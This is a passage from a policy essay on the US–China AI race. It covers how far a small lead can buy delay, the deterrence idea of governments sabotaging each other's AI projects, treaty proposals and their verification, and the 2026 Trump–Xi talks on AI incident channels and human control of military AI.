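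Amodei's own target shows the real difficulty. The September essay argued that "an extra year or two" before the critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Arithmetic limits how much of that a leader can get alone. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed while a follower *L* months behind continues at the leader's old pace. The follower draws level after

L / (1 − s) months.

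If a leader with an eight-month lead slows to half speed and the follower keeps its pace, the follower catches up in 16 months. By then the leader has made eight months of progress instead of 16, a delay of eight months. If the leader slows to three-quarters speed, the follower takes 32 months to catch up, but the total delay is still eight months. Whatever speed the leader chooses, it cannot delay its progress by more than its lead before the follower catches up. The year or two a regime needs is one and a half to three times an eight-month lead, and three to six times a four-month one.

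This calculation would be too pessimistic if Chinese companies depended heavily on copying American models, because slowing those models would then slow the Chinese ones too. The nine-month forecast from DeepSeek's researchers suggests that they do depend on copying, but only to a limited extent. Amodei accepts that the United States cannot do everything alone and wants it to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Given these numbers, Lifland's complaint that the essay contains little about such coordination is fair.

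### Deterrence in place of a lead

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that no country could safely win by being first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time, and Schmidt had spent much of the previous two years estimating how far behind China was. They argue that China would notice an American crash program to build superintelligence and act to stop it, and that the United States would do the same to China.

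*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which governments would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate them through AI. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened government would begin with espionage, then secretly damage its rival's training runs, then openly attack power plants or data centers, and as a last resort bomb them. Each side knows this, which should deter both from trying to dominate the other. The paper recommends that governments make these threats clear, build data centers far from cities, and keep dangerous models and chips away from terrorists. Both countries have an interest in keeping them from terrorists, whichever country is ahead.

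Deterrence of this kind does not require the two sides to be equal, since a country eight months behind can still cut a rival's power line. But that country has to recognize a decisive project before it succeeds. The history of the bomb suggests this is difficult, because the CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet test was almost four years too late. A government watching an AI company might make the opposite mistake and attack a project that was no threat. Nuclear deterrence also threatens a response to an event that is hard to mistake, whereas AI research advances a little every week, so neither side would know which advance might bring an attack.

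Hendrycks and co-authors can answer that an AI project is easier to watch than a Soviet reactor was. Large data centers use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images, and the companies that run them have thousands of employees and weak security by military standards. Governments could also reduce the risk of mistakes by agreeing on limits and letting inspectors check them. Adding limits and inspections is sensible, but it turns deterrence into a regime that needs the same time and trust. The paper explains why exploiting a lead would be dangerous more convincingly than it explains how two frightened governments would remain calm.

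### Agreement between near-equals

A small lead might make a treaty easier to reach because, unlike in 1946, both sides would have something equal to exchange. Other arms treaties fit this idea fairly well. Britain and the United States accepted parity in battleships, and the Soviet Union agreed to give up its medium-range missiles only after the Americans had deployed some too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, because most of its members accepted a permanently inferior position, but the two countries that wrote most of it were nuclear powers of comparable strength.

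Several current proposals would begin with the two countries nearly equal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in capping the size of training runs and tracking advanced chips. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research deliberately, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. This fits the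 lesson of the test ban, since developing ways to check an agreement takes years and can begin before anyone has decided to sign.

The main objection is that if the United States pauses development while it negotiates, China can prolong the talks and catch up. A full pause of twelve weeks, the length of the Washington conference, would use up about a third of an eight-month lead. A pause as long as the final stage of the INF talks would use up all of it. A short lead makes China more willing to negotiate, but it also leaves the United States less time to be patient and makes a failed negotiation more damaging.

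If the talks fail and the Chinese government is determined to race whatever happens, Lifland's fallback is for the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. An American government could also reduce the risk by negotiating first and pausing only once China pauses too, much as Hughes offered in 1921 to scrap American ships only if the other naval powers scrapped theirs. Negotiating first would give up some of the signal that Lifland wants to send, but it is much easier to imagine a president agreeing to it.

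Verification is the harder problem. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, much as they could measure a battleship. They cannot easily detect better training methods, which steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. A limit on computing power would therefore have to fall over time or rely on increasingly intrusive checks. Stalin refused far-reaching inspections in 1946, and American companies might now be almost as reluctant to show Chinese inspectors their code. An agreement limited to what outsiders can observe would be quicker to reach, as the 1963 test ban was, but it might leave out the research that matters most.

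### What the two governments did in 2026

In July, after Kimi K3 came out, little of the American debate was about a treaty with China. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks. The newspaper that published the article belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies that made the new models. The three policy questions in the article were how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI.

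Talks between the governments became more concrete in September. A few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, Xi and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November.

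Describing the plans on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

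An incident channel is one of the few measures that governments have set up in the time that a lead of months would provide. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line opened that August. Two days before the U.S. and Chinese leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff an AI channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still be useful, because if an AI system attacked foreign networks by accident, a quick explanation might prevent the other side from treating the attack as an act of war.

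Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, under which no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This goes further than the promise that President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work. The Chinese account is also less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the state news agency's report, says that Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Until China confirms the agreement, Bessent's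 version is best treated as one side's account.

The two leaders differed more openly about wider rules. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by sounding more cooperative, since a country that is behind has less to lose from rules that slow everyone down, and the Chinese report of the meeting contains no offer of inspections or limits on training.

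American policy meanwhile combined talks with pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing for the lead and agreeing to keep humans in charge of military decisions, and he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei recommends a similar combination, along with a slower pace. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
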